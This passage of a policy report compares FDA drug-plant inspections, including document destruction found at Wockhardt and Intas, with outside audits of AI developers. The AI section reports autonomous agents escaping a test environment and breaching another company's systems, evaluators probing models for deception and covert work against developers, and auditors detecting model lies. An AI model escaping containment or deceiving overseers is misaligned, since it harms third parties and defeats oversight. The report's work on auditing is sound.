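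These cases don't show how often inspectors miss fraud, because fraud stays unknown if no insider speaks and no inspector finds the false records. The FDA therefore shouldn't treat a lack of tips as good evidence that a plant is free of fraud, especially if its employees have reason to fear their managers.

After the inspection, AveXis promised to tell the FDA within five business days whenever its quality staff received a credible allegation about data in an application for a biological product. If AveXis had followed that rule when it told Novartis on March 28 that the allegations deserved further investigation, the FDA would have known by April 4, seven weeks before it approved Zolgensma. Five senators asked whether the FDA would revive a rule on falsified data that it had withdrawn. Requiring all companies to report credible allegations promptly would be better than relying on promises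 from companies that have already been caught.

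## Frauds that inspectors found on site: Wockhardt, Intas and a recent case

Insiders revealed the frauds at Able, Ranbaxy and AveXis. At plants owned by two Indian drugmakers, Wockhardt and Intas, inspectors themselves found hidden or altered records. A confidential tip could have prompted any of these visits, but the FDA based its published findings on what its inspectors saw, read and heard at the plants.

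### Wockhardt's Waluj plant

The FDA inspected Wockhardt's plant at Waluj, in western India, from March 18 to 22, 2013, according to *WOCKHARDT LIMITED, AURANGABAD, INDIA RECEIVES WARNING LETTER (7/18/13)* (Friedman, 2013). It is unclear whether the plant had notice, but managers probably knew that inspectors were coming, because the FDA did not start surprise visits in India until the following January.

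*Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors* (Gaffney, 2013) describes how an inspector saw torn original records in the waste area and asked a quality assurance employee to bring them. The employee brought other papers and insisted, "No, this is all of the records." The inspector went back and found the originals in a different bag. They included test worksheets, batch records and stability protocols.

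Scrip reported that inspectors also found unofficial batch records, torn in half, for about 75 batches of injectable drugs. Workers at such plants examine filled vials for particles and other defects, and too many defects can hold up a batch. The torn records showed that many of these batches had failed the visual check because of black particles, fibers or glass. Staff who record defects on an unofficial form first can choose what to put on the official one.

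A manager told inspectors that staff had used the unofficial forms "one or two times." Other employees said he had ordered the practice and regularly reviewed the forms. When inspectors confronted him, he admitted he had lied.

Some staff destroyed evidence in front of the inspectors. When an inspector asked what was in some unlabeled vials, a laboratory analyst began emptying them into a sink. *Why Wockhardt's Waluj facility is under lens* (Balakrishnan, 2013) quotes the FDA's warning letter to the company: "You limited the inspection." The inspectors never learned what the vials had contained, so the incident is strong evidence of obstruction but reveals little about the drugs.

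A remote request would probably not have turned up the torn records. Wockhardt could have sent the official batch record for each of the 75 batches without mentioning the others. Even on site, one inspector had to ask at least six times for the test data on a tablet and got them only at the closing meeting. But the plant also made a product for export to the United States that it had not told the FDA about, and shipping records might have revealed that without a visit.

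The FDA banned imports from the plant in May 2013, Processing Magazine reported, and sent the warning letter on July 18. The agency recommended that outside consultants interview current and former employees and establish how far managers were involved. Wockhardt's chairman called the problem "an inexcusable lapse," according to Rediff (2013), and the company appointed a new head of quality.

Four days after the warning letter, the FDA began another inspection of Waluj and the company's Chikalthana plant. BioPharm International's *Wockhardt Receives FDA Warning Letter* reports that inspectors found analysts at both plants running "trial" chromatography tests before the official ones. They found this even though the company had been under an import alert for two months and had every reason to expect more scrutiny. The company also had a lot to lose, since the Chikalthana plant had sales of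 $283 million in 2012–13 and made a heart drug for which Wockhardt held 26 percent of the US market.

RAPS's *FDA Warns Wockhardt for Destroying CGMP Documents* describes a later case in which an inspector found unofficial notebooks that did not match the official data, and a failing result that the company had left out of its records.

### Intas's Sanand plant

Three inspectors arrived at Intas's plant in Sanand, in the Indian state of Gujarat, on November 22, 2022, and worked there on and off until December 2. The FDA was piloting unannounced visits in India at the time, but it did not state in its warning letter whether this visit was one of them.

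On the first day, the inspectors found bags of torn and shredded records under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck. The truck held hundreds of bags and was about 150 meters from the plant, waiting for clearance to leave the special economic zone, according to their Form 483, FDA (2022). The inspectors questioned the driver, who helped them establish that the waste came from Intas.

One of the bags under the stairs was wet and smelled strongly of chemicals. The laboratory's general manager said that someone had spilled acid and mopped it up with tissues. Six days later, a laboratory officer gave a different account. He had heard that inspectors were walking toward the balance room, so he tore up his printouts, threw them in the trash and poured acid on them "to destroy the evidence of the tests that he was working on," which had given results that varied too much.

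His panic suggests that at least some staff did not expect inspectors in that room. But employees said the waste dated from November 21 and 22, so some of it was from the day before the inspection. That could be ordinary disposal, or someone might have begun clearing out records before the inspectors came.

#### Connecting the scraps to the official records

When an analyst weighs a sample, the balance prints a slip showing the weight and the time. A torn slip is weak evidence unless inspectors know which test it came from. Intas employees helped the inspectors piece slips together and identified the batches. The inspectors then compared the times on the slips with the equipment log in the laboratory's computer system and found that they did not match.

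The slips also showed that an analyst had weighed samples from the same batches several times within about 45 minutes. According to FDA's warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023), the drug was amitriptyline, an antidepressant, and the analyst admitted that he had not reported all the results. The physical evidence, the computer log and the interview all supported the same conclusion, so the finding is much harder to dismiss as misfiled paperwork.

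The inspectors found a similar mismatch in the plant's air records. Engineers kept an unofficial paper list of alarms, and scraps of it recorded high humidity and low pressure differences on November 20 and 21. Plants that make sterile drugs rely on pressure differences to keep dirtier air out of clean rooms. The official monitoring software contained none of these notes. Staff had classified all the alarms as noncritical and explained most of them as "Cleaning activity."

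Inspectors at Intas also found that the laboratory had underreported microbes. Laboratories check clean rooms for microbes by sampling surfaces, growing the samples on plates, and counting the colonies. One analyst had counted the colonies and a second had checked the plates, but the inspectors saw more colonies on the same plates than the laboratory had reported. For a swab from a sterile filling line, the laboratory had reported "Nil." A second signature is a weak control if both people know what result managers want, or if neither looks carefully.

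Inspectors also found that analysts could adjust by hand how the chromatography software measured a peak, and that reviewers saw only the final version. In one case, an adjustment lowered an impurity result for a drug stored for 36 months enough that no investigation was required. Intas then used the lower result to justify a longer shelf life. In another case, when the laboratory remeasured the peaks consistently during the inspection, an impurity that had passed was over its limit.

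The FDA had cited similar problems at Sanand in May 2019, and Intas had promised to fix them. The company's response to the 2022 inspection also seems to have been too narrow. By May 2023, Intas had known for six months that the FDA doubted its data. Inspectors who visited another Intas plant that month found that staff had manipulated particle and defect counts to keep products within rejection limits (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA warning letters address CGMP, clinical study plan failures*).

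#### The cisplatin shortage

The Sanand plant supplied more than half of the generic cisplatin and carboplatin in the United States, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. Both drugs treat many common cancers. Intas voluntarily shut the plant after the inspection, and by early 2023 both drugs were scarce. In a survey of academic cancer centers published that June, 93 percent were short of carboplatin and 70 percent were short of cisplatin. One practice in Virginia gave some patients with uterine cancer 60 percent of the best dose of carboplatin, then 80 percent after a small delivery.

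The shutdown also affected methotrexate, another cancer drug. Intas's American distributor had held 33 percent of the US market for the injectable form, according to *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children’s Oncology Group Institutions*, a survey of hospitals that treat children with cancer.

The shortage began before the import ban. Clinics were already rationing when the FDA put the plant on import alert on June 1, 2023, about six months after the inspection. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the agency's drug center, criticized Intas for suspending operations without contacting the agency first, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage*. Her complaint is partly fair, because the agency could have tried to negotiate a slower or partial shutdown. But a company that has just learned its test results are unreliable also has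 good reason to stop shipping injections.

The market made the shutdown much more damaging. Cisplatin could cost as little as $6 a dose, so few companies wanted to make it. Other manufacturers raised carboplatin output after March but could not fill the gap, partly because changing a sterile production line requires FDA approval. A wholesale buyer for thousands of hospitals understood the danger in December but did not raise an immediate alarm because it feared causing hoarding.

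The FDA responded by allowing imports of cisplatin from China. It also let Intas resume exporting cisplatin and carboplatin if each batch passed an independent review, as the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023) reported. Intas began making cisplatin again about a year after the inspection, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin*. In November 2025, the plant was still under an import ban that exempted both drugs, according to ProPublica's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*.

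It is unclear whether the shutdown did patients more good than harm. The warning letter directly links carboplatin to one finding, an undercount of microbes in the monitoring samples for a batch. The undercount is a reason to worry about the room where workers filled the vials, but it does not show that any vial was contaminated. The rationing certainly hurt some patients' treatment. The inspectors were right to report what they found, but when one plant makes half the supply of a cancer drug, the FDA should probably have a plan to replace that supply before it inspects the plant.

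### Intas's Dehradun plant, 2025

From September 8 to 17, 2025, the FDA inspected a third Intas plant, in the northern Indian city of Dehradun. Its warning letter of March 30, 2026, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 721151*, describes changes that a software vendor made to electronic batch records on instructions from a quality assurance employee. The changes were "not captured in the audit trail." The FDA did not state whether it gave the plant advance notice, although by then it was making many more unannounced visits in India.

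In one record, the vendor replaced the ID number of the employee who had dispensed a material with another employee's. If the first number belonged to someone who was untrained or absent that day, the change would have hidden a violation.

Intas replied that the vendor had only corrected inaccuracies, which could be true if someone had entered a wrong number by mistake. But even an honest correction should appear in the audit trail, and an inspector who read this batch record and its audit trail would have seen nothing unusual.

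Inspectors learned about the changes from written messages between the employee and the vendor, which the plant gave them during the visit. The FDA does not say whether the plant volunteered these messages or, if inspectors asked for them, why. Intas promised to review all its emails to this vendor. The FDA found that inadequate, partly because the plant had not planned to check its communications with other software vendors.

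The laboratory findings concerned a tablet that had repeatedly tested too weak after storage. In July 2025 the plant introduced a revised test method. When a sample used as a control still gave a low result, staff blamed a "solution preparation error," although the laboratory's own check had rated the preparation "satisfactory." They discarded the low result and left it out of the final report.

The FDA cited this as an inadequate investigation but did not accuse the laboratory of inventing data. Intas later tested every unexpired batch on the US market, and all passed. These passes are fairly reassuring about the tablets, but they depend on the revised method, and the FDA was not satisfied that Intas had explained why results varied so much.

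### Which findings needed a visit

The inspections that began in March 2013, November 2022 and September 2025, and the follow-up at Wockhardt, produced very different kinds of evidence. This table sorts the main findings by the least access that might have been enough to expose them.

| Least access needed | Wockhardt | Intas |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the building | Torn records moved between bags; unofficial defect records; vials emptied into a sink | Torn weighing slips; acid in the trash; undercounted colonies; unofficial alarm list |
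| The original computers | Trial tests before official ones | Peaks remeasured to lower impurity results |
| A well-chosen records request | Undisclosed product for the United States | Frequent dismissal of failed tests; missing validation batch; messages to the software vendor; discarded low result |

From January 2020 until the inspection, Intas's Sanand plant opened 479 investigations into failing test results and dismissed 264 of the failures, or 55 percent, as invalid. The FDA could have requested a list of these investigations without leaving its offices in Maryland. Laboratories do make mistakes, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove fraud, but it would have been a good reason to ask for 20 of the investigation files. In the files they reviewed, inspectors found that staff had dismissed failures without a sound scientific explanation and reported passing retests.

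The Sanand plant also left a failed batch out of a process validation report. Requesting the report alone would not have revealed this, but also requesting a list of all failed tests could have, because the plant had opened an investigation into that batch. To hide the batch, the company would have had to falsify the list too.

A subtler clue was the plant's report that no sample from its cleanest areas had exceeded the action limit for microbes in nearly three years. Suppose the plant took 8,000 samples and a well-run plant exceeds the limit in one sample per 1,000. The chance of a perfect record would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.999^8,000). If the normal rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 45 percent, and a perfect record is little reason for suspicion. So the FDA would need figures from comparable plants before treating a clean record as suspicious, and it would still have to send someone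 to look at the plates.

FDA staff in Maryland could also have remeasured the peaks from copies of the chromatography files, but an analyst who hides a trial test is unlikely to include it in the files the plant sends.

How much inspectors can learn only by visiting a plant also depends on how it keeps its records. At Sanand, the instrument that measured water content could store its data electronically, but the laboratory did not use this feature. The paper printout was therefore the only original, and once someone had torn it up, inspectors could find it only in the trash. If the plant had saved every result to a system that analysts could not edit, inspectors might have found the repeated tests without searching the trash. The vendor's changes at Dehradun show that such a system must also be protected from outside contractors.

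Inspectors probably had to visit to make the findings in the first row, but a visit still might not have been enough. Once the truck had left the economic zone, they would have had little chance of recovering the slips it carried, and the laboratory would eventually have thrown away the plates. Sending three people also helped the FDA, because one inspector found the bag under the stairs while a colleague was following a different lead.

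## How reliable inspections are

A lone inspector might have given the Sanand plant a better result, so an inspection's outcome depends partly on who conducts it. It is also unclear how much patients can learn about the drugs from a good result.

### Do good results mean fewer recalls?

The most direct evidence comes from medical device plants. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether the FDA's classification of an inspection predicted how soon the plant would have a recall. They used 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006, and adjusted for differences between plants, such as how many products each made and its recent recalls.

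The classifications did predict recalls. According to the study's appendix, plants classified "no action indicated" had about a third less risk of a recall at any given time than plants classified "official action indicated." If 100 plants with the worst classification had 30 recalls in a year, 100 otherwise similar plants with the best would have about 20. A good result is therefore informative, but most of the risk remains. The inspections themselves may cause some of the difference, because companies often recall products after inspectors find serious problems.

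The classifications became unreliable predictors when the same inspector kept returning to a plant. Whatever the inspection result, the risk of a recall was also 21 percent higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. The figure for third visits is less certain because there were only 171. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports that Ball saw this as a sign of complacency.

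The risk rose when the same person made consecutive visits, but not when someone else had inspected the plant in between. Visits by returning inspectors ended in official action about as often as first visits, so leniency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Returning inspectors may have kept looking in the same places.

According to DOTmed (2017), the researchers estimated that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20 percent. The estimate assumes that inspectors' familiarity with a plant causes the extra recalls. The FDA did not assign inspectors at random, so it might instead have sent the same person back to troubled plants. That explanation is less likely because the pattern also appeared in routine inspections alone.

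*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found a similar pattern in Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 percent more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this partly to fresh eyes and partly to some inspectors being stricter than others.

The effect found for devices probably has the same direction for drugs but a different size. The FDA uses the same three classifications for both, and in both industries inspectors look for sound procedures and proper investigations. But device recalls can also result from faulty designs, while a generic drug copies a product that already works. Many drug plants are also abroad, where long advance notice and unreliable translation can weaken an inspection.

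Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality too. In 2017 Ball called them "hard to manipulate," according to *UI study*, an article in a manufacturing trade magazine. But in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025), Ball acknowledged that companies have some discretion over recalls. An honest company may recall a batch that a dishonest one would leave on sale. If a plant hides its failed tests well enough to pass inspection cleanly and avoid a recall, the inspection counts as a correct prediction in a study like this one.

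### Differences between inspectors

The best evidence on drug inspectors is also old. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analyzed 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 inspectors from 1990 to 2003. They adjusted for the kinds of drugs each plant made, the reason for the inspection and the result of the plant's previous inspection.

In this draft paper, 18 percent of the inspectors who could be assessed individually differed significantly from the average in how often their visits ended in official action. The strictest inspector's visits were 44 percentage points more likely than average to end that way. Recent practice also seemed to matter. Visits by inspectors who had made ten inspections in the past year were 20 percentage points more likely to end in official action than visits by those who had made five. Experience from the year before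 that had little effect, perhaps because inspectors forget what they don't use.

These differences are hard to take literally, because an increase of 20 percentage points is larger than the entire official-action rate of 13 percent that GAO reports for fiscal 2019. Their direction is more credible. The published version, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011), also found considerable differences between inspectors, which depended partly on training and experience.

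The research does not show which inspectors were right. A strict inspector may find real problems that others miss, or may treat minor faults as serious ones. If the FDA sends its strictest inspectors to the worst plants, those inspectors will also look stricter than they are. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing visits to the same frequently inspected plants, and they report that the FDA tries to vary who visits each plant.

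Inconsistency between inspectors does harm even when nobody misses a fraud. Manufacturers and inspectors told researchers that it makes companies hesitate to improve their processes. A company that has changed nothing since the last visit can point out that the previous inspector accepted its process, but the next inspector may question a new one.

The amount of notice can also change a plant's result. Ball testified about a working paper that compared results at the same Indian plants before and during the FDA's pilot of unannounced visits. The odds of official action were nearly 250 percent higher without notice. Comparing the same plants gives better evidence than comparing different ones, but the announced and unannounced visits took place at different times, and the FDA may have sent more inspectors to the unannounced ones.

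The FDA could measure how consistent its inspections are by sending two teams to the same plants a few weeks apart, without telling the second team what the first had found. If the teams often disagreed, a single visit would be weak evidence. Even perfect agreement would not prove that inspections catch fraud, because both teams could miss the same hidden records.

### What the pandemic did to the failure rate

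The share of inspections that result in a call for official action depends heavily on which plants the FDA visits. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes research by the economist Emily Cuddy and colleagues on inspections from 2012 to 2022. In 2022 the FDA made 79 percent fewer foreign inspections and 35 percent fewer domestic ones than in 2019. The official-action rate in 2019 was 14 percent for domestic inspections and 9 percent for foreign ones, and both rates had doubled by 2021.

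The plants that inspectors visited during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as those they did not visit, so the higher failure rate does not mean that drug plants became twice as bad. GAO's figures show the same effect. The official-action rate rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2019 to 30 percent in fiscal 2021, but total inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so the FDA found about half as many seriously deficient plants (roughly 110 official actions, down from 220).

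Cuddy and colleagues also found that compliance was worse at plants that had gone longer without an inspection, and they warned that the delays might have exposed patients to lower-quality drugs. That is plausible, but they measured inspection results, not drug quality. Macher and colleagues found a similar link in their older data, but it disappeared when they controlled for lasting differences between the most frequently inspected plants. The link may partly reflect differences between plants rather than an effect of the long gaps.

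### Side effects of generics made in India

A 2025 study by In Joon Noh, Ball and other researchers measured harm to patients instead of inspection results. The researchers used drug labels to find where companies made generics, then matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. They compared 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 percent of them from India, with 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, an article on an Australian rheumatology site. ScienceAlert reports that the Indian drugs had 54 percent more serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability or death, than those made in the United States.

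The difference was clearest for older generics, which tend to have lower profit margins. Ball argues that their makers have more reason to cut costs, and that manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation for the difference because the drugs' designs are equivalent.

The matching rules out some alternative explanations, but the patients may still differ. The FDA's database contains reports of harm after people took a drug, and the drug may not have caused it. Ball argued that random errors in the reports would not produce such a strong result. That is right, but the errors may not be random, because doctors or patients may be quicker to report problems with a foreign drug they already distrust. Ball's own experiments found that American consumers and pharmacists strongly preferred US-made drugs to Indian and Chinese ones.

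The study also compares countries, not plants that passed inspection with plants that failed. Because the FDA had approved these drugs and most Indian plants pass their inspections, the result gives reason to doubt that a pass guarantees equal quality. A more direct test would be to buy the same drug from plants with different inspection results and have a laboratory test samples without knowing which plant made each one.

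### Vacancies and inexperience

If results vary with the inspector, staffing affects the quality of the FDA's evidence as well as the number of inspections. Most drug inspectors belong to a general pool of about 230 positions based in the United States. GAO found that 9 percent of these positions were vacant in November 2021 and 16 percent in June 2024. RAPS reported that vacancies across all groups of drug inspectors, including those who specialize in foreign plants, rose from 25 to 73 in fiscal 2023 before falling to 51.

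Hiring alone did not solve the problem, because the general pool lost as many inspectors as it gained (105) from October 2021 to June 2024. Of those who left, 61 percent moved to other jobs in the FDA, 29 percent left the agency and 10 percent retired. By May 2024, about 63 percent of inspectors had joined within the previous five years.

FDA officials told GAO that travel was the main reason inspectors left. Inspectors may spend 25 to 75 percent of their time traveling, and one traveled for 41 hours to reach an inspection in China. Another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. On a three-week trip to three plants, the report on the first plant may be due before the inspector gets home. The FDA's agreements with European regulators have made the travel burden worse in one respect, because a larger share of the remaining trips are to India and China.

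Pay, training, workload and the strain on family life also contributed to inspectors leaving. At least 29 percent of those who moved to other FDA centers got a raise, which averaged 30 percent. But at least 42 percent moved at the same salary, so higher pay probably would not have kept everyone.

A new inspector usually needs two to three years of experience before inspecting foreign plants alone. In June 2024, 36 percent of inspectors in the general pool lacked that experience. Experienced inspectors also get less done when they have to train new ones.

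Inexperience can lower the chance of detection even if the number of visits stays the same. In the earlier example, where 2 percent of a plant's records are false, an experienced inspector who traces 100 of them has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one. A new inspector might trace only 50 in the same time and recognize half of the false ones, which cuts the chance to about 40 percent.

Suppose that 100 plants out of 1,000 have falsified records in this way. Experienced inspectors would catch 87, so only 13 of the 913 plants that passed, or 1.4 percent, would have falsified records. New inspectors would catch 40 and miss 60, or about 6 percent of the 960 plants that passed. With new inspectors, the FDA would report the same number of visits but fewer serious findings, so the industry might seem to have improved.

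### The 2025 staff cuts

In March 2025, HHS proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, according to GAO. BakeryandSnacks' *FDA foreign inspections tick up despite massive workforce losses* (2025) reports that Michael Rogers, the agency's top inspections official, left abruptly. GAO notes that, as of December 2025, the government had not published full details of how the changes affected the FDA's workforce.

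The damage was clearest in food inspections. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that foreign food inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed the staff cuts.

Routine and for-cause drug inspections rose in fiscal 2025, but the number of visits does not measure how thorough they were. In May 2025 Makary, then the commissioner, indicated that the agency would shorten foreign inspections so that it could make more of them. Shorter visits give inspectors less time to trace records or follow leads.

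The newest count, from March 2026, is 200 drug inspectors. GAO's figures imply that about 216 posts were filled in June 2024. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but they suggest that the workforce shrank somewhat. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still short of staff in November, but its vacancy figure covers the whole FDA and does not separate out inspectors.

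### More training and better targeting

The FDA has raised the maximum salaries it offers inspectors and has let new ones join foreign inspections earlier, alongside a senior colleague. GAO also recommended a plan to address travel, workload and work-life balance. The FDA had held off on cutting inspectors' travel because that would mean fewer inspections in the short run. In March 2026 it told GAO that it was hiring and looking for ways to reduce the burden on each inspector, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

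Miller and Zeta describe more structured training, clearer career paths and partnerships with other federal training programs to certify new inspectors sooner. They write that the new model is "not a move to generalists" and will deepen specialized expertise, but they also want inspectors to be able to work across product areas when needed. That could help cover shortages. But if Macher and colleagues are right about recent practice, a drug inspector who spends a year on food may return less able to spot problems in a drug plant.

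Training is worth having, but the evidence on particular courses is mixed. In the draft by Macher and colleagues, inspectors who had taken a course on sterilization were more likely to produce an official action, while those who had taken courses on active ingredients or pre-approval inspections were less likely to. Better-trained inspectors may know which faults are harmless, or the FDA may have sent them to different plants. The agency should therefore judge training by whether inspectors find known problems, such as errors planted in a set of records, and not by how many violations they report.

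The FDA also plans to give lower priority to plants with stable operations and a record of compliance. The device study offers some support for this, because good inspection results are informative. But before the FDA lengthens the gap between visits, it could check whether the last clean report came from a new inspector working alone or from someone who had visited the plant several times in a row. If so, it should probably send an experienced drug inspector who has never seen the plant to do the next inspection, along with a trainee.

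## What outsiders can inspect at AI developers today

Outsiders usually examine AI developers by invitation, on terms the developers help write, whereas FDA inspectors can enter a drug plant whether or not its managers want them there. Until recently, outsiders also saw mainly the finished product.

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on examples or tasks. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, as well as logs, code versions, lists of data and test results. These training records are the closest thing an AI developer has to batch records. Outsiders need them to check most training claims, which are statements about how a developer made a model, such as how much computing power the training used.

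### From finished models to training runs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They sent questions to a model over the internet and read its answers. British and American government institutes tested some models before release. A few collaborations with government institutes also included access to internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks covered how the companies were run.

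Every copy of a model has the same weights, so evaluators can test a single copy, whereas drug testers may have to judge 2 million tablets from a sample of 100. But nobody can test a model in every situation, and evaluators can learn little from its answers about how the developer trained it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident at OpenAI, in which the company's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo writes that the problem arose much earlier in development.

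Outside access widened somewhat during 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test their most capable internal models. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire. None of these was a training record, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

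The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was also narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. By contrast, FDA inspectors worked at Able Laboratories on 29 days and could pursue whatever they found.

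In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training and question employees. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access," according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

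OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The plans give the groups some evidence from training:

| Group | What it will examine | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether training encourages this | Selected checkpoints and training data; records of interventions during training |
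| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for good results | Sampled checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the internal workings of models | Model internals |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

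METR's assignment comes closest to inspecting a batch, because METR can set its own priorities within the run. But someone who reads one batch record cannot tell whether the plant made another batch and hid it. The groups are also looking mainly for dangerous behavior and are not auditing OpenAI's statements about its data or computing power.

OpenAI controls how much access outside assessors get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can request more access during their six weeks on site, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the program falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo without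 a definite finding after four months of work.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they do | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface; the company's written statements about training | Test for dangerous abilities; interview key staff | Possible now |
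| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training logs and data; records of computing use; internal safety documents | Repeat some company tests; check that the audited model is the one in use; interview staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; any process or decision | Monitor continuously for undisclosed training; review major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
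| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; facilities and staff at short notice | Make unannounced inspections; test hardware for tampering; use several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

They judged that level 1 matched the best practice at the time and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The dates for those two levels depended on large investments starting soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top levels would cost several million dollars a year.

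The main difference between the levels is whether they can detect fraud or only error. A level 1 auditor who asks how a company trained its model gets a written assurance and largely has to believe it. A level 2 auditor sees some original records, but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An undisclosed training run could therefore go undetected at either level. Level 3 should catch most concealment, including large hidden runs if the company accounts properly for its computing power. Level 4 should work even against a rich company determined to cheat.

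FDA inspectors read samples of records over days or weeks, as at level 2 of this scale, but they can arrive unannounced, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for level 4. Much of level 4 depends on technology that does not yet work well enough, such as hardware that can produce proof of what it computed. A surprise visit needs only a legal right or a contract, and people who know what to ask for, so developers and auditors could probably try it much sooner than those parts of level 4.

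The pilots of late 2026 seem to fall between levels 1 and 2. They include training records and conversations with staff, but most cover only selected models and questions. METR's access at Anthropic may go further.

### How much deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internal calculations, the number of queries they could make, and their size. How much each of these helped depended on what the auditor was trying to find out.

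In one task, the auditor estimated whether a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped most, and inside access added little, because the difference can be measured from the model's outputs.

In a second task, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, much as the generic drug maker Bolar put another company's drug into its own capsules. Auditors who saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they could also see the model's internal calculations.

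In the third task, auditors had to spot lies by four language models. The score is the chance that an auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors averaged 0.92 with 100 exchanges and one layer of the model's internal calculations, and 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges and no internal layers. They reached 0.98 with 3,000 exchanges and one layer. Deeper layers generally added very little.

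Those scores were for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds of lies, the average score for auditors with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made the result worse. FDA inspectors have a similar problem if they look only for frauds they already know.

The study supports asking for the access a particular audit needs, because a developer that refuses one kind of access might offer another that works as well. But the models in the first two tasks were tiny, and all three tasks examined finished models. Goyal and colleagues did not measure what auditors gain from training data or logs. More queries to a finished model are unlikely to replace those records when auditors are checking a claim about how a company trained it.

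### What the law requires

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

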